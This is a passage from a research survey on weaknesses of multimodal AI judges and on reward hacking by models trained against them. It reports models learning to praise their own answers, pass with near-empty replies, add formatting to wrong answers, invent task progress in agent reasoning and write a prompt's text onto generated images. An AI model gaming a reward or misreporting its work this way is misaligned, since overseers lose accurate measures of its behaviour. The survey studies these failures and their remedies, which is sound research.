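| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 40.6 | 14.3 | 54.8 | 32.8 |

Some of the misses are debatable, because about one in seven of the harmful edits to written answers only removed detail or nuance, such as replacing "a Tesla" with "a vehicle". A judge could reasonably leave the score unchanged after such an edit. But even if the judges missed all of these edits, they also missed many real errors.

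Pairwise judging was clearly better, probably for two reasons. A judge scoring on a five-point scale may not deduct a whole point for a small error, whereas a judge comparing two answers can choose between them based on any difference. The error is also easier to spot when the two versions differ in only one place. Real answers from two different models differ throughout, so the advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

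Pairwise judges also tended to pick a winner when the answers should have tied. They treated at most 23% of the harmless edits to written answers as making no difference.

The pointwise results look worse when compared with those for harmless edits. GPT-5.4 changed its score after 56% of the harmful edits to written answers, but also after 52% of the harmless ones. It missed far fewer errors when the prompt asked for separate scores on criteria such as trustworthiness and completeness, and Khan and colleagues recommend prompts of this kind. But a change in any relevant score counted as a detection, so asking for more scores gave more chances to record one. With these prompts, GPT-5.4's scores changed after about 72% of both the harmful and the harmless edits. The measure ignores whether scores rose or fell, so the harmful edits may still have lowered them more consistently.

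For written answers, pointwise judges had the most trouble with errors of visual grounding (wrong objects, attributes or spatial relations) and of context or culture. In one example, the original answer described a cardboard tiger that stuck out into a supermarket aisle and hid the cereal boxes behind it. The edited version placed the tiger behind the front row of boxes. The edited sentence still reads well, so a judge can catch the error only by checking the photograph.

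For generated images, physical and causal errors, such as a glass that falls and doesn't break, were the hardest category in both forms of judging. Mismatched styles and cluttered scenes were the easiest, because they are obvious at a glance.

When judges were given the original as a reference, the share of errors they missed fell to 15–22% for written answers and 22–30% for images. Here a miss meant that the judge gave the flawed version a perfect score. Errors in rendered text, such as a misspelt shop sign, were surprisingly hard to catch even when judges had the correct picture for comparison.

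More reasoning didn't reliably help, and in pairwise judging it generally made results worse. Some judges described an error in their written justification but didn't lower the score. This was more common in pointwise judging but accounted for only a small part of the misses.

### Following the text instead of the image

*Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines why judges miss visual errors. The judge might misread the image, or it might read the image correctly but still follow the response's description of it. The researchers call the second failure response anchoring.

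To separate misperception from anchoring, the researchers changed only the visual details in correct responses and tested whether judges preferred the originals. They also asked each judge directly about the image. When a judge failed to prefer the original, they attributed the verdict to misperception if it answered the image question wrong, and to anchoring if it answered correctly.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed in 30.5% of the comparisons, with 14.0 percentage points from misperception and 16.4 from anchoring. Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, failed in 23.5%, with 9.4 points from misperception and 14.1 from anchoring. So in more than half of each judge's failures, the judge could answer the visual question when asked directly. The split is approximate because a model can guess the right answer to a direct question. Both judges are also small models.

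Both judges chose the original response more than 80% of the time when the altered one also contained bad reasoning. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% when the reasoning was sound and only the visual details were wrong. A test set full of badly reasoned wrong answers would therefore overstate how well a judge checks images.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found a similar effect in newer judges. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and added an explanation that supported the answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and explanations. In the basic version, it was not told to deceive anyone. Fourteen judges then accepted or rejected the answers to 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. The table gives the average share of answers they accepted.

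| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Correct answers | 76.7% | 87.4% |

The explanations made the judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, but not clearly better at telling them apart. Correct answers were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be accepted than incorrect ones, and adding an explanation raised an answer's chance of acceptance by 11 to 13 points. If these verdicts were the reward in training, adding a plausible explanation would raise the expected reward about two-thirds as much as getting the answer right.

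The content of the explanation mattered, since generic filler made the judges slightly stricter. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36–39% passed with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with filler. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques. On average these worked no better than plain explanation, and the most rhetorical were no more effective than the least.

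The judges answered only 52% of these hard questions correctly on average, and a judge that doesn't know the answer has more reason to rely on the explanation. But persuasive explanations also caused errors on easy questions that the judges could answer themselves. On the main set, two judges became stricter when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 38.5% of wrong answers without explanations and 32.3% with plain ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna also accepted fewer. GPT-5.4's acceptance rate rose from 64.6% to 72.9%. The model that wrote these explanations wasn't trained to please a judge, so the results don't show how much a model with that training could increase the effect, for example by praising its own answer.

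### Training a judge on minimally edited answers

The same kind of edit can supply training data. The researchers behind *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* started with correct responses from an existing dataset and had a strong model, such as GPT-5, list the visual details that each one relied on. The model then wrote two worse versions. With the bicycles, the three might be:

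- **Correct.** "There are three bicycles and each needs a lock, so the owners need three locks."
- **Visual error only.** "There are two bicycles and each needs a lock, so the owners need two locks."
- **Visual and reasoning errors.** "There are two bicycles and each needs a lock, so the owners need five locks."

The pipeline discarded any altered version whose final answer was still right. This produced about 3,000 sets whose correct order was known without asking people to rank them.

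The judge scored all three responses and was trained with GRPO to put them in the right order. The reward was 1 for the right order, 2/3 if one neighbouring pair was swapped, 1/3 for a worse order and 0 for a complete reversal. Because the second response is as fluent and logical as the first, the judge can't reliably get the full reward by assessing the reasoning alone.

On comparisons where only the visual details were wrong, the trained version of Flex-Judge-VL-7B failed 14.3% of the time, down from 23.5%. Misperception and anchoring both fell, but anchoring fell more. The researchers also tested two trained judges on Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, which measures how well judges agree with people on ordinary outputs.

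| Judge | Correlation with people's scores | Pairwise accuracy without ties | Distance from people's rankings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 0.404 → 0.466 | 62.3% → 64.5% | 0.517 → 0.505 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 0.419 → 0.457 | 66.3% → 69.1% | 0.498 → 0.444 |

These gains are modest, and the trained 7B judge still trails GPT-4o when their correlations are averaged in the same way. The researchers describe the 7B judge's scoring, with a correlation of 0.466, as comparable to GPT-4o's, with 0.439. But only GPT-4o's figure is a mean over the benchmark's 14 tasks. The 7B judge's mean over those tasks is 0.303 before training and 0.350 after.

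Most of the gain in agreement with people came from training on preferences of any kind, rather than from the edited answers. In a separate comparison with 10,000 training examples per version, ordinary preference pairs raised the 7B judge's correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Minimally edited pairs raised it to 0.458, and the ranking reward brought it to 0.476. The edits may matter more for catching visual errors, but this comparison didn't measure that.

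### Errors that cost the model nothing

Training doesn't discourage an error that the judge never detects, because the error doesn't lower the reward. In GRPO, a caption with the error gets the same score, and therefore the same advantage, as an otherwise identical caption without it. Best-of-N can't filter out the error either, because the two captions tie.

The overall share of errors that a judge misses is a poor measure of how serious the problem is. Suppose a model's captions contain 60 wrong colours and 40 wrong positions. One judge misses 40% of all errors at random. A second catches every wrong colour but misses every wrong position, so it also misses 40%. With the first judge, each error still lowers the score by an average of 60% of what it should, so training can reduce both kinds. With the second, training can remove the wrong colours, but fixing the positions doesn't raise the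 score. If training removes all the wrong colours, the judge will find no errors in captions that still contain 40, and the share it misses will have risen from 40% to 100%.

The captions could also contain more wrong positions. If the judge rewards detailed captions, the model can score higher by stating where everything is, even where it has to guess.

Real judges probably fall between these two, since their misses are partly random but concentrated in certain categories. Khan and colleagues warn that judges with such blind spots could reinforce the errors they ought to correct. Planting errors before training can show which categories a judge misses, but only among those someone thought to test.

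## What happens when a model is trained to win a judge's approval in words?

A written response can include claims about its own quality, such as that it is accurate and complete, as well as claims about the image. A judge that relies on the response for facts about the image may also accept the claims about quality, and training then makes them more common. Models trained against a judge have learned to praise their own answers, reply with almost nothing, add headings to wrong answers and pad their captions. Several of these habits appeared in training runs that had another purpose.

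### Turning comparisons into a reward

The clearest case with images is in *Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which proposes a two-stage method for training MLLMs on human preferences.

The researchers first train a generative reward model. Given an image, a question and two answers, it lists the criteria it will use, compares the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. It is trained on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, including 30,000 pairs from a dataset about helpfulness. The reward is +1 if the model gives the preferred answer the higher score and −1 otherwise, including when the scores tie. Only the scores and the format of the output affect the reward. A model that picks the preferred answer for its confident tone therefore gets the same reward as one that picks it by checking the image.

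The reward model then supplies the scores for training the MLLM with GRPO. The MLLM writes n answers to a question, and the reward model compares each answer with every other one. Zhou and colleagues call this grouped comparison. An answer's reward is its average score:

reward of an answer = sum of its scores against the other answers / (n − 1)

Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. The table shows their rewards and GRPO advantages before and after adding a paragraph of self-praise to C, which leads the reward model to score C higher.

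| Answer | Scores, no praise | Reward | Advantage | Scores, C praises itself | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 against B, 9 against C | 8.5 | +1.22 | 8 against B, 7 against C | 7.5 | 0 |
| B | 6 against A, 7 against C | 6.5 | 0 | 6 against A, 6 against C | 6 | −1.22 |
| C | 4 against A, 5 against B | 4.5 | −1.22 | 9 against A, 9 against B | 9 | +1.22 |

Grouped comparison makes the scores more accurate on ordinary answers. According to the project page for *Generative RLHF-V*, it raised the correlation between the reward model's scores and people's from 0.37 to 0.43 on Chen and colleagues' 2024 benchmark. But C's praise appears in every comparison, so averaging doesn't remove the effect.

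### The over-trained model

Zhou and colleagues also overtrained one version of Qwen2-VL-7B to see how it would fail. In both stages, it went through five epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual two.

The model began to add long passages praising its own answers. When asked to name a famous landmark in a photograph, it named Diamond Head Crater in Hawaii, gave some details and then wrote that its answer "meets the highest standards of accuracy and completeness". GPT-4o, the benchmark's judge, described the response as accurate and complete.

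| Benchmark | Before training | Two epochs | Five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | 81.3 | 103.6 | 113.3 |
| LLaVA-Bench-Wilder | 61.8 | 72.0 | 73.7 |
| MIA-Bench | 52.6 | 62.3 | 58.7 |
| MM-Vet | 60.3 | 63.9 | 58.5 |
| MM-Vet-v2 | 53.0 | 59.1 | 50.9 |

On the two LLaVA benchmarks, the judge compares each answer with a reference answer. A score above 100 means the judge rated the model's answers higher than the references. The over-trained model scored higher on both LLaVA benchmarks and lower on the other three. On MM-Vet and MM-Vet-v2, it did worse than before any of this training.

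The researchers then removed the praise by hand and had the answers scored again. The over-trained model now scored below the normally trained one. Before the removal, it had led by 9.8 points on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, so the praise must have added more than that to its score. The answers themselves had also become worse, perhaps partly because training capped responses at 512 tokens and praise took up space that the answer could have used.

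According to the project page, self-praise also inflates scores on benchmarks whose scoring resembles the reward model's. A developer who tracked progress only on the LLaVA benchmarks would have concluded that five epochs were better than two.

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard against drift, was weak, with β set to 0.02. Under the formula for the ideal solution, a bonus of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a self-praising answer by e^5, or about 150. This is only a rough estimate because GRPO rescales the scores.

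This is a case study with one over-trained model and one expert judge. No humans rated the answers, so even the finding that the answers got worse depends on model judges. The researchers also lengthened both stages at once, so it is unclear whether the reward model became easier to exploit or the MLLM just had more time to find a weakness that was already there after two epochs.

### What the headline gain shows

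As their main result, Zhou and colleagues report that the normal, two-epoch version improved four MLLMs by 18.1% across seven benchmarks, compared with 5.3% for ordinary training on human preferences. But AI models score at least three of these benchmarks, and probably most of the others, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well with AI judges.

The researchers reject this suspicion because the normal version improved on all five benchmarks in the table above, while the self-praising version didn't, and because the normal version's answers contain no self-praise. This is a good argument against self-praise as the cause, but it doesn't rule out subtler habits, such as writing longer answers, that the reward model and GPT-4o might both overrate.

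The results for each benchmark are more informative than the average. The next table gives the mean gain in points across the four models, calculated from the published scores. The last column is for GRPO with an ordinary reward model, which outputs a score without reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain with Generative RLHF-V | Gain with an ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | +41.1 | +32.1 |
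| LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild | +20.9 | +4.3 |
| MM-Vet-v2 | +9.8 | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench-Wilder | +8.8 | −2.3 |
| MIA-Bench | +8.7 | +1.7 |
| MSS-Bench | +8.5 | +2.0 |
| MM-Vet | +5.1 | −2.5 |
| Average | +14.7 | +5.2 |

The average gain is 14.7 points, or about 32% if each gain is measured relative to its starting score. It isn't clear how the researchers arrived at 18.1%. MM-SafetyBench accounts for 40% of the total gain, and the ordinary reward model achieved most of that gain too, probably because the researchers trained on safety preferences in both cases. The next largest gain is on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, where self-praise raised scores the most.

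Without MM-SafetyBench and the two LLaVA benchmarks, the average gain is 8.0 points, against 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. So the method probably improves the models, though by less than the headline figure. Human ratings would be needed to measure how much.

### Did the reward model stop reading the image?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that over-training weakened the reward model's ability to read text in images. It then relied on what the answer said about itself instead of checking the answer against the image.

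They report no reading tests of the reward model before and after over-training, so this remains a guess. It also doesn't explain GPT-4o's verdicts, since the same praise raised the scores GPT-4o gave even though nobody had over-trained it in this experiment. The experiments on response anchoring also showed that judges often follow a response's account of an image even when they can read the relevant detail correctly.

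A simpler explanation is that people usually prefer thorough answers, so the reward model learned to reward signs of thoroughness, and a claim to be thorough is an easy sign to produce. If that is right, judges that receive no images should have the same weakness.

### Near-empty replies that pass

The text-only experiments in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a training run that went wrong. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, a reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. By the end, the model was writing only openers such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution, and the judge kept passing them.

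Zhao and colleagues then sent ten such replies to a range of judges, using questions from five datasets. The replies included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in several languages. None contained an answer, so every pass was a false pass. They also measured how well most of the judges agreed with people on 500 ordinary replies.

| Judge | Average false pass rate | Worst case | Agreement with people on ordinary replies (κ) |
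|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge's agreement with people barely predicted this failure. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary replies (κ = 0.88), but it passed the single word "Solution" 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. Ordinary models rarely reply with one word, so a validation sample is unlikely to contain such a reply.

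These rates explain the collapse. If a model can solve 60% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems and the judge marks its attempts accurately, its average reward is 0.6. It would get about 0.9 by answering every problem with only the word "Solution".

The larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, did far worse than Qwen2.5-7B. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When the judges reasoned before answering and the researchers took a majority vote over five attempts, the 72B model's average false pass rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7B model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better on mathematics. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, possibly because the judge had been solving the problem itself and then matching its own answer to the reference. The rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of general questions, but only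 from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other.

The last two judges in the table, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B, both started from Qwen2.5-7B. An earlier team had trained Multi-sub RM on 160,000 marked replies, which lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. For Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of failing replies, each consisting of only the first sentence of a solution. None of the ten test replies appeared among them. The extra examples reduced the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9% and hardly changed agreement with people. The training seems to work against similar tricks, but these tests don't show whether it works against self-praise or other habits unlike the training examples.

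Models can win a judge's approval by adding material as well as by leaving it out. In *ScalePRM* (2025), another text-only paper, models learned to append an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The generative reward model graded the appended problem instead of the real one and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test set fell to nearly zero. Closing this loophole required format rules, such as allowing only one final answer and nothing after it.

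### Formatting that turned wrong answers into right ones

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), a blog post from April, describes another text-only case, in which the model kept answering the questions but changed how its answers looked. Su was training four models, each with four mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs behaved strangely. In that run, Qwen3-4B answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. Little changed for about 400 training steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

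GPT-4o marked both sets, so testing on SimpleQA could not reveal the hacking. The result looked like genuine learning that carried over to new questions because SimpleQA had played no part in the training.

Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training by searching each reply for the correct answer.

| Model | Accepted by GPT-4o | Contains the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
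| Qwen3-4B before this training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on a mixture of rewards | 4.7% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o accepted the hacked model's replies about six times as often as the original model's, although they contained the correct answer slightly less often. Of the replies it accepted, 85% did not contain the correct answer. The post's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of accepted replies, but the table shows it is a share of all replies. Su doesn't explain why the acceptance rate was 95% on the training curve but 31.3% on the sample, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

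Random error can't explain the result. GPT-4o graded the same replies five times, and its acceptance rate stayed between 32% and 34%. It gave at least 95% of the replies the same grade every time.

The hacked model's replies were longer and full of headings, bold type and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% of them had a section of made-up "Key context", compared with at most 13% in any other run. To test whether the layout mattered, Su had GPT-4o reformat the other models' replies without changing their answers. On SimpleQA, this raised their acceptance rates by 11 to 12 percentage points, or by 15 to 17 points when GPT-5 did the reformatting.

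This is strong evidence that GPT-4o favoured the layout, but the size of the effect is less certain. A model that reformats an answer may also correct it, and GPT-5 would probably do so more often. The hacked model also gained 26 points over the original, about twice what the others gained from GPT-4o's reformatting. The made-up context may explain some of the difference, because it gives reasons to believe the answer.

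Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem since. That is encouraging, but the problem was already rare. If it occurs in one run in 16, there is a 36% chance that it would not appear in another 16 runs with the old prompt.

### Judges that trust an agent's own account

When an agent operates websites, phones or desktop programs, the judge typically sees a series of screenshots, a list of the agent's actions and the agent's written reasoning. That reasoning can contain claims of success, much like self-praise, but the screenshots often show whether the claims are true.

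*Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) tested whether a judge follows the agent's stated reasoning or the record of its actions. In one example, a user wanted a hotel package in Japan starting on March 30, but the agent clicked the date March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the task a failure. The researchers then replaced the agent's reasoning with a claim that it had selected March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. The screenshots and clicks stayed the same, but Gemini changed its verdict to success.

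The full experiment used 800 recorded attempts at web tasks and nine judges. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agents' reasoning in several ways, and the researchers measured how much each kind of rewrite raised the false pass rate. Inventing progress raised it most, by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Sounding more confident typically added 5 to 10 points. The false pass rates of the more robust judges, such as o4-mini, started low and rose less. Blaming the website for imaginary faults raised o4-mini's rate by 7.5 points, which more than doubled it.

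The same paper has the best available test of whether judges accept such claims because they misread images. The researchers replaced every screenshot with a written description, so GPT-4o read only text. Invented progress still raised its false pass rate by 17.5 points, from about 23% to 41%. With the screenshots, the increase was 27.3 points, from about 29% to 56%. Misreading images may therefore explain some of the effect, but roughly two-thirds of it remained when the judge saw only text.

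Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning helped. When the agent invented progress, the warning cut the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the reasoning would block the trick completely, but judges also use it to understand what the agent was doing. Without it, o4-mini recognised up to 13 percentage points fewer real successes. The researchers conclude that these remedies mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from fake.

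Nobody trained the agents in this experiment to mislead a judge, so it shows that judges can be misled but not how easily training would teach agents to do it. A smaller test in the paper suggests that it wouldn't be hard. Two agents built on GPT-5 mini attempted 50 web tasks, and one of them had instructions to reason confidently and play down any problems. Their real success rates were nearly identical, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's rate by 22.9 percentage points, and GLM-4.1V overestimated it by 19.6. Training that rewarded agents for these judges' approval would favour the confident style even though it completed no more tasks.

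*MobileGym* (May 2026) includes a small audit of a judge's verdicts on a phone agent before and after training. Qwen3.6-Plus misjudged 8.5% of the original agent's attempts and 11.9% of the trained agent's. *MobileGym* attributes the increase to the trained agent's more complex attempts, which contained more statements for the judge to take at face value. But the audit covered only 118 attempts in total, so these rates probably correspond to five errors and seven, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 had the same overall error rate, but its errors were split differently between the two agents.

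Judges of screen-based agents can do well on ordinary attempts. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, Qwen3-VL-Plus agreed with two annotators on task completion (κ = 0.83) and intermediate steps (κ = 0.87). False passes tended to occur when another window hid the result of an action and the judge had only the agent's history to go on, where the action looked successful.

Newer judges may also be harder to persuade, at least in some settings. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (October 2026), a robot was supposed to pass a pen from its left arm to its right and put it on a plate. The right arm never took the pen. A Qwen judge detected this, but changed its verdict after the researchers added one false log line reporting the task as complete. But the paper also describes earlier work on agents that generate videos. In that work, a favourable log made Qwen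 judges accept most near-misses but hardly affected GPT and Claude judges on single clips. The earlier work recommends hiding the log when the judge has to assess something visible.

### Captions and the judge's taste for length

Captioning provides the clearest evidence that a model trained against a judge will learn whatever that judge prefers. *CapRL* (2025) reported that some judges reward long captions and others short ones. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with GRPO against two judges, and the captions changed in opposite directions.

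One judge was UnifiedReward-2.0, a reward model trained on many short captions from text-to-image datasets. Under this judge, the captions shrank until the model wrote only ":description". The other judge was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, which gave higher scores to long captions, and the model learned to write lengthy passages only loosely connected to the image.

Yang and colleagues measured how useful the captions were by having a language model answer questions about the images from the captions alone. The table gives the model's average accuracy on eleven benchmarks and, separately, its accuracy on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts.

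| Source of the captions | Average | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 39.9% | 65.6% |
| Trained against UnifiedReward-2.0 | 38.4% | 54.9% |
| Trained against Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Trained on the CapRL++ reward | 48.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without this training | 48.3% | 80.2% |

Captions, particularly those of charts, became less useful when the model was trained on UnifiedReward-2.0's scores. The version tested presumably came from before the model's output collapsed to ":description", because its captions were still enough to answer more than half the questions about charts.

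Training with the other judge produced captions that were padded but still more useful than the original ones. Reward hacking and real improvement can happen in the same run, because a longer caption usually contains more facts. The average rose by 2.6 points, compared with 8.4 for the CapRL++ reward, so the model missed most of the improvement it was capable of.

Penalising length, the obvious remedy, may only lead models to adopt other tricks. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a text-only paper, describes models that learned to win the approval of a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by writing excessively long replies, repeating earlier turns of the conversation and asking needless questions. A reward based on length led to new tricks. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers couldn't afford to use it as the judge in training.

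Yang and colleagues replaced the judge's opinion of a caption with a test of how useful the caption is. A language model that cannot see the image answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone, such as one about the colour of a frisbee, and the reward is the share it answers correctly. The researchers kept only questions that a vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. Praise in a caption doesn't increase the reward because it doesn't help the language model answer the questions.

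Longer captions still tend to earn more reward, since they are more likely to mention whatever the questions ask about. The researchers therefore added a separate length reward, which a caption receives in full up to 2,048 tokens and loses completely beyond 3,072. The evaluation in the table also works almost the same way as the reward, which favours their method. On a different caption benchmark that uses GPT-based judging and matching algorithms, the trained model's coverage score rose from 59.3 to 73.7, but its factual accuracy score rose only from 79.3 to 80.5. One likely reason is that an invented detail lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer.

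## What raises the score of a generated image without making it better?

A generated image can score higher without being better if it contains things that the scorer overrates, such as writing, strong colours or people who weren't in the prompt. Researchers have added some of these by hand to measure their effect. Others appeared when they trained a generator to raise its score or searched for images that scored well.

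These scores come from two kinds of model, which may have different weaknesses. A prompted judge is a general-purpose MLLM that receives the image with instructions or a question. A trained preference model learns from many pairs of images in which people chose the better one, and returns a single number. HPSv2 and PickScore, two common examples, are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. UnifiedReward and HPSv3 are newer and are built on vision-language models.

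*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups training rewards by what they measure. Some measure looks and human preference, including HPS, PickScore and Aesthetic Score. Others measure whether the image matches its prompt, including VQAScore, an object detector and an MLLM fine-tuned to check the match. The researchers trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, on one reward at a time to see how each affected its behaviour. They argue that such rewards can be hacked because each covers only part of what people want. For example, a detector that finds two dogs may give full marks even if both are ugly, so training on its score alone doesn't reward the generator for keeping them attractive.

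### Writing the prompt on the picture

In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how much simple image edits inflate the scores of prompted judges. Their benchmark, FRAME, has 500 images, 100 each of animals, people, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. To get images of varying quality, they changed details of many prompts before giving them to the image generator DALL-E 3. If the prompt asked for three flamingos drinking in a meadow, they might tell the generator to draw four in a rainforest. People then rated how well each image matched the original prompt, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.57, so judges had plenty of room to overrate most images.

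Eight judges scored the images from 0 to 5 before and after each edit. Three edits added text to the image: the whole prompt, one keyword from it, or the words "Reference Image". Four others drew boxes around the main objects, changed the brightness, changed the gamma (which mostly affects the midtones), or added a black border. The eighth, a beauty filter, was used only on images of people.

The table gives the average change in points, calculated from the published averages for each domain. Keywords and boxes don't apply to the outdoor scenes, which have no main objects.

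| Judge | Score before | Whole prompt | Keyword | "Reference Image" | Boxes | Brightness | Gamma | Border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | +0.10 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.63 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.40 | +0.27 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.47 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
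| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | +0.21 | +0.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | +0.82 | +0.18 | +0.28 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.13 | +0.64 | +0.22 | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | +0.82 | +0.17 | +0.13 | −0.11 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Average | 2.25 | +0.40 | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

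Writing the prompt on the picture was the most consistent trick. It raised the average score in all 40 combinations of judge and domain, and more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's average for animals, from 0.83 to 1.74. If anything, the scores should have fallen, because the judges were asked to consider quality as well as relevance, and printing a sentence across a photograph of flamingos makes it a worse picture.

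Drawing boxes around objects had a large effect on two judges' scores and little effect on most of the others. GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05 with the boxes. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a box signals that an object is present, even when its shape, number or position is wrong. The beauty filter changed scores by at most 0.15 points, raising them for four judges and lowering them for the other four.

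The smaller effects in the table may not be real. For each judge and domain, the researchers tried 16 strengths of brightness and gamma and reported whichever worked best. Suppose a change in brightness had no real effect, but each setting moved the judge's average at random by about 0.05 points. The best of 16 settings would still show a gain of about 0.09. Picking the best setting can't explain the effect of the written prompt, for which they tried only five positions, or of the boxes, which involved no search. No people rated the edited pictures, some of which may have looked better with more light.

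Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. Both boxes and the written prompt fooled GPT-4o more easily than GPT-4.1 mini. The newest judges in the experiment date from April 2025, so current ones may react differently.

Hwang and colleagues ran three further tests with GPT-4.1 mini only:

- **Pairwise judging.** They generated a second set of images from the same prompts and had the judge compare the two sets. In four of the five domains, the first set won no more often than the second. After they wrote the prompts on the first set, it won more often in all four. Both sets came from the same generator, so many pairs were probably close, and a slight bias can decide a close pair.
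- **Combined edits.** They tried every pair of edits and reported the best one for each domain. The second edit added between 0.01 and 0.08 points to the best single edit. Hwang and colleagues call the increase substantial, but most of it came from the first edit.
- **Warnings.** They told the judge to disregard superficial changes that don't affect how well the image matches the prompt. The inflation from the written prompt fell only from 5.8% to 5.3%, and from borders only from 10.4% to 10.1%. When the judge reasoned before scoring, borders had less effect, but boxes began to inflate the score.

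A June 2026 study of adversarial robustness also found that small deliberate changes to an image can inflate judges' scores.

### The clock with the time written on it

People chose the tricks in FRAME, but *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that found a very similar one, even though it wasn't set up to look for it.

Their method steers an image while the generator is making it. The generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many steps. At each step, the method predicts what the finished picture will look like and shows that prediction to a vision-language model with a yes-or-no question. It then calculates which small changes would make "Yes" more likely and nudges the picture in that direction. From time to time, it also discards the candidates with the lowest scores. The reward compares the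 model's raw scores for the two words:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(score for "No" − score for "Yes"))

If "Yes" leads by 2, the reward is 0.88. If the two are equal, it is 0.5.

The researchers wanted an image of "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", which image generators tend to get wrong. The judge's question was "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced an image with "4:45" written on the clock face, without moving the hands, and the reward was high. This is close to FRAME's most effective edit. It also satisfies the question literally, since the clock does show the text "4:45".

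One of the two remedies Sabour and colleagues tried was a longer question that ruled out the known tricks. This worked when it had to exclude only a few tricks. With four or more conditions it became unreliable, and the search tended to get stuck on mediocre pictures.

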